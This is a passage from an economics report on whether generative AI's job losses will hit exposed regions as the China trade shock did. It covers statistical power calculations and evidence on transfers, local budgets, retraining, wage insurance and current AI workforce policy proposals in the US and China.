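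No published study appears to have measured whether generative AI has affected deaths, drug use, migration or house prices in the regions more exposed to it. Forecasts of those harms are still based entirely on evidence from trade, robots and other past shocks.

### How large a regional effect would be visible

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect, which requires the true effect to be about 2.8 times the standard error. Autor and colleagues' estimate of trade exposure's effect on 2019 employment rates had a standard error of 0.59 points per standard deviation of exposure, so the smallest effect they could detect with that probability was about 2.8 × 0.59 = 1.65 points.

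For AI, the same gap between places would require a much larger national loss. The ten most exposed zones have only 1.2 times the average exposure. If exposure is roughly bell-shaped across zones, one standard deviation is about 8% of the average. If job losses are proportional to exposure, then

Smallest detectable average loss = 2.8 × standard error ÷ 0.08

The table shows this threshold for two levels of precision. The last column gives the threshold if job losses are three times as uneven as exposure, a ratio close to Digital Planet's projection for San Jose.

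| Standard error | Losses proportional to exposure | Losses three times as uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 points, as in the trade study | 21 points | 7 points |
| 0.20 points | 7 points | 2.3 points |

The lower standard error may be realistic over a few years, because places have less time to diverge for other reasons. Even with that error, a standard comparison would reliably detect an effect only if AI had lowered the employment rate in the average zone by at least 7 points, or by at least 2.3 points if losses were very uneven. The national totals rule out a 7-point fall unless something else offset it.

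The losses among young workers are much smaller than that. People aged 22 to 25 hold less than 10% of the jobs in the payroll data, and a little over half of those jobs are in the two most exposed fifths. If the 19% shortfall were entirely due to AI and nothing offset it, it would amount to roughly 1% of all jobs. A city with 1.2 times the average exposure would lose about 0.2 percentage points more of its jobs than an average city, a difference no regional study could distinguish from ordinary variation.

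Researchers would do better to compare young workers in exposed occupations across places. Data for this are becoming available. In *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Microsoft's records to produce the first nationally consistent estimates of AI use in every county. For counties with few users, they based the estimates partly on data from neighboring counties, which could blur the local differences that a regional study needs to measure.

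### How long the China shock took to show

China joined the WTO in 2001. Late 2026 is four years after ChatGPT's release, so the most comparable moment would be late 2005, when imports were still surging and most economists still expected displaced workers to adjust. The paper by Autor and colleagues that started the debate about regional damage appeared in 2013.

Economists could have detected some of the damage from import competition well before 12 years had passed if they had been looking for it with the right data. Later research found that overdose deaths had begun to diverge soon after 2000 and that movement out of exposed places had changed within two years. Many teams are now looking for AI's effects using payroll records only months old, so finding little after four years means more than it would have in 2005.

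The lack of a visible effect in employment data is weak evidence about regions, because an effect would have to be large to show up. Past warnings of job losses are no more reliable as evidence of harm. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), a report from Anthropic, cites a prominent study that judged about a quarter of American jobs vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate.

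AI's early effects may also be a poor guide to its later ones. Chinese factories were already selling large quantities of finished goods by 2005, whereas AI assisted with only about 6% of American working hours in mid-2026. AI agents that can carry out whole projects had only recently reached workplaces, so most available employment data reflect the effects of chatbots.

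## Whether public policy softened the harm

Public money replaced only a small part of the income that exposed places lost to Chinese imports, and local governments there cut services as their tax revenue fell. Retraining and wage insurance helped displaced workers, but few received either. The trade evidence therefore mostly shows what happens when public support is weak, and anyone forecasting harm from AI has to make an assumption about whether support would be better.

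### What exposed places received

In 2013, Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated how yearly wages and government payments in a commuting zone changed with each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker.

| Income or payment | Yearly change |
|---|---|
| Wages, per working-age adult | −$549 |
| All government transfers, per resident | +$58 |
| Medical benefits, mainly Medicare and Medicaid | +$18 |
| Social Security retirement benefits | +$10 |
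| Social Security disability benefits | +$8 |
| Income assistance, including food stamps | +$7 |
| Education and training aid | +$4 |
| Unemployment benefits | +$3 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | +$0.23 |

The wage loss is measured per working-age adult, while the transfers are measured per resident, including children and retirees. If two-thirds of residents are of working age, the wage loss is about $366 per resident, and transfers replaced roughly a sixth of it. The largest transfer was medical care, which families can't use to pay other bills such as a mortgage.

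Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for retraining and longer unemployment benefits for people who lost their jobs to imports, did almost nothing to soften the harm. Disability benefits rose about 36 times as much as payments from that program. Autor and colleagues estimate that about one in ten people who lost work because of imports went onto disability insurance, which requires recipients to show they can't hold a substantial job.

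Transfers were still higher in exposed places in 2019, mainly because of Social Security and Medicare. Autor and colleagues suggest that these programs replaced lost pay mostly by supporting people who had stopped working, which may be one reason employment rates stayed low. Even with transfers included, income per person grew 1.8 percentage points less from 2000 to 2019 in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th.

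### Local budgets and crime

American local governments raise about 61% of their revenue themselves, and property taxes are by far their largest tax. Feler and Senses (2017) found in *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods* that house prices and business activity fell in places exposed to Chinese imports, and that tax revenue fell with them.

In a draft of their study, Feler and Senses estimate that each extra $1,000 of imports per worker reduced local spending per resident by 7.7% on public welfare, 6.8% on public housing, 2.4% on public transport and 0.9% on education, relative to less exposed places. Education takes up about 45% of local budgets, so even a 0.9% cut is a lot of money. Schools also had more students per teacher, because young people stayed in school longer when there were fewer jobs for them.

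Spending on police and fire protection did not change, but property crime rose by 3.5%. *Economic Shocks and Crime*, by Dix-Carneiro, Soares and Ulyssea, found that crime also rose for a time in the Brazilian regions most affected by tariff cuts in the 1990s. It also found changes in those regions' public services, job markets and income inequality, any of which could have contributed.

The budget results generally held up when Wang, Spreen and Yang (2022), in *A Replication of “Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods”*, repeated the published analysis with different samples and without statistical weights.

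Grants, mostly from state governments, supply most of the rest of local revenue, but they did not make up for the lost taxes. Grant formulas depend on population and poverty, not on how much revenue a place has lost. A state also has less to give when the rest of its economy is struggling. This second problem could be worse with AI, because if exposure is as even as the 2023 scores suggest, cities across a state could lose revenue together. Only the federal government could then make up much of the difference.

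### Retraining and wage insurance

Trade Adjustment Assistance covered about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training (Leibenluft 2026, *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*). Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million jobs over roughly a decade.

Trade Adjustment Assistance had been unreliable since Congress created it in 1962. Officials approved none of the first 26 applications. The approval rate reached 81% in 1980, then dropped below 15% in the next two years after the Reagan administration took a harder line. Even successful applicants often waited months or years for help. Congress let the program lapse in 2022.

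Early evaluations found that Trade Adjustment Assistance did little even for the people it reached. Leibenluft cites a 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica that put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. Participants lost earnings while they trained, and after four years they had only roughly caught up with similar unemployed people. But the evaluation covered the Great Recession, when even well-trained people struggled to find work, and four years may have been too short to capture the benefits.

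*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) used better data on about 300,000 displaced workers. The Labor Department assigned applications to investigators roughly at random, and some investigators were much more lenient than others, so similar workers from the same industry had different chances of getting help for reasons unrelated to their skills.

Workers who received assistance gave up about $10,000 in earnings while training, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than comparable workers. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. By the tenth year, however, their yearly earnings were no higher than the comparison group's.

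The gains faded only in states where training was short, and Hyman suspects that the skills people learned there became obsolete. AI could make this problem worse, because a displaced clerk might train for a job that AI can do a few years later.

In areas with above-median unemployment, the program also made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another commuting zone and 28 points more likely to change industry. Some factory workers who stayed in exposed places might therefore have left if they had received more support.

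The assistance cost an average of about $50,000 per worker for two years of training and benefits, and Hyman estimates that it earned a yearly return of between 0% and 9.1%. At that price, helping 2 million displaced workers would have cost about $100 billion. Helping 9.3 million, the number of jobs at risk in Digital Planet's central forecast for AI, would cost about $465 billion. The return could be lower in a program that large because many more graduates would compete for the same openings.

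Wage insurance is a simpler option for older workers. From 2009, if workers over 50 took a new job that paid less than their old one, a federal program paid them part of the difference, up to $10,000. Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared people just above and just below the age limit. According to Leibenluft, they found that the program raised the chance of having a job by 8% to 17% in the first two years and total earnings by $18,000 over four years. It brought in more government revenue than it cost.

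Wage insurance might suit experienced specialists who lose their jobs to AI, because it rewards them for taking a new job quickly, even one that pays less. But the old $10,000 limit would cover little of a well-paid worker's loss. If an analyst's salary fell from $110,000 to $50,000, it would cover only a sixth of one year's loss.

Assistance may also have reduced the political backlash. Yotam Margalit, whose work Leibenluft discusses, found that voters in 2004 punished the president's party more for job losses caused by foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was larger where officials had denied assistance to a greater share of workers. Another study linked higher approval rates for assistance to a slightly lower vote share for Donald Trump in 2016.

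### Tariffs and aid to places

The United States tried to bring factory jobs back with tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018 and 2019. In *Help for the Heartland?*, Autor, Beck and colleagues (2026) found that the tariffs had not raised employment or earnings in the protected regions by 2023. China's retaliatory tariffs reduced employment for a while, especially in farming.

The policy still seems to have helped the party that introduced it. In an earlier version of the study, Autor, Beck and colleagues (2024) found that people in protected regions became more likely to vote for Trump in 2020 and to elect Republicans to Congress. Voters may therefore reward a government for restricting AI even if the restrictions save no jobs.

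The tariffs came long after many factories had closed, so their failure is weak evidence about whether slower import growth would have saved jobs. Leibenluft notes that the United States could have used special safeguards against the import surge in the 2000s but did not. Slowing AI adoption before layoffs would be more like using those safeguards than like imposing the later tariffs.

Economists know even less about whether investment in exposed places would have helped, because there was little of it. A program for communities that lost jobs to NAFTA took more than three years to start paying out and received less than $45 million in total. Congress created a broader program for trade-affected communities in 2009, but it had ended by 2012.

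Research on struggling regions in general is more encouraging. Autor and colleagues cite evidence that higher demand for workers raises employment more where many people are out of work, and that low-wage workers benefit most from job growth there. This is a reason to try place-based investment after a concentrated AI shock, but it doesn't show that such investment would have rescued Hickory.

### Stronger safety nets abroad

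A generous welfare state evidently does not prevent these harms. The radical right gained votes in import-exposed regions of western Europe too, and men in Denmark and the Netherlands also die at higher rates after mass layoffs. Weak public support therefore probably did not cause most of the harm.

Public policy could still reduce these harms. The European studies don't measure how many more people would have died or voted for the radical right if benefits had been weaker. The American evidence that generous Medicaid programs limited the deaths linked to robots is only suggestive.

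Other rich countries also rely less on local taxes to pay for public services, as Feler and Senses point out. A factory closure should therefore do less damage to school budgets there, even if it eliminates just as many jobs.

### Proving that AI took a job

Investigators could approve an application for trade assistance only if they found that imports or offshoring had reduced a company's sales or production. AI would be much harder to identify as the cause of layoffs. An insurer might introduce AI, move some work abroad and merge two offices in the same year, while its sales keep growing. Its managers may not know how many of the resulting layoffs were due to AI.

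The losses among young workers since 2022 seem to come largely from reduced hiring. Many of the people who lose out, such as new graduates, may therefore never have been hired, and a program for laid-off workers would not help them.

The Century Foundation, a think tank, has proposed extending trade assistance to cover automation, partly by using an official list of affected occupations. The list would avoid some disputes over individual layoffs, but it could quickly become outdated, as the 2023 exposure scores for court reporters and paralegals did.

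Leibenluft would instead give most of the help to all displaced workers, with extra support for people whom AI affects in unusual ways. He thinks it would be perverse to treat a well-paid worker displaced by AI much more generously than a low-paid worker who lost a job for another reason. The evidence on trade assistance supports him, because officials' efforts to screen out ineligible workers also delayed or denied help to many who were eligible.

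### Current proposals for AI

Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's uneven effects call for targeted, adaptive policy instead of sweeping intervention. Targeting saves money if officials can identify who needs help, but trade assistance programs often failed to do this. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* sorts the policy options into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts".

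Others want a new program ready before large job losses appear. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan works out the cost of insuring workers against displacement by AI. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the size of the losses does not justify waiting. The long delay before trade assistance started working is a strong argument for at least setting up the administration early.

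Autor supports universal basic capital, which would give everyone a share in the AI economy through investments. Most people depend on their skills for income, so they have no protection if those skills lose value. In his interview with Gardels, he called shared ownership a "hedge" against that loss. He prefers it to a universal basic income, which he thinks voters would reject as paying for other people's leisure. He also believes people have more say in a democracy when others see them as contributing to the economy.

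Shared ownership would send some of AI's profits to towns that lose jobs, but investment accounts opened at birth would do little for today's workers. At a 5% return after inflation, $1,000 invested for a newborn would be worth about $2,400 at age 18. A displaced clerk would need $400,000 to earn $20,000 a year at the same return.

China is trying to slow the job losses themselves. On October 23, 2026, its State Council told local governments to be careful about how widely and quickly they deploy AI in labor-intensive industries and to minimize disruption to workers. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, describes such a clear call for slower adoption as new. The government still wants AI to spread but hopes to gain time for retraining.

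Many Chinese economists doubt that the government can pay for enough retraining or social security. One warns that social security reform could take 10 to 20 years. Weak consumer demand also gives companies a strong reason to cut labor costs. Some of the new jobs the government promotes, such as labeling data for AI, have a reputation for low pay and few prospects.

China has also made some layoffs harder. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, describes a Beijing case in which an arbitrator ruled that a company could not legally dismiss someone just because AI could now do the job. He suspects that the authorities see such rules as a way to gain time, not as a permanent solution. The ruling doesn't help China's growing number of graduates looking for a first job, because companies can still stop hiring.
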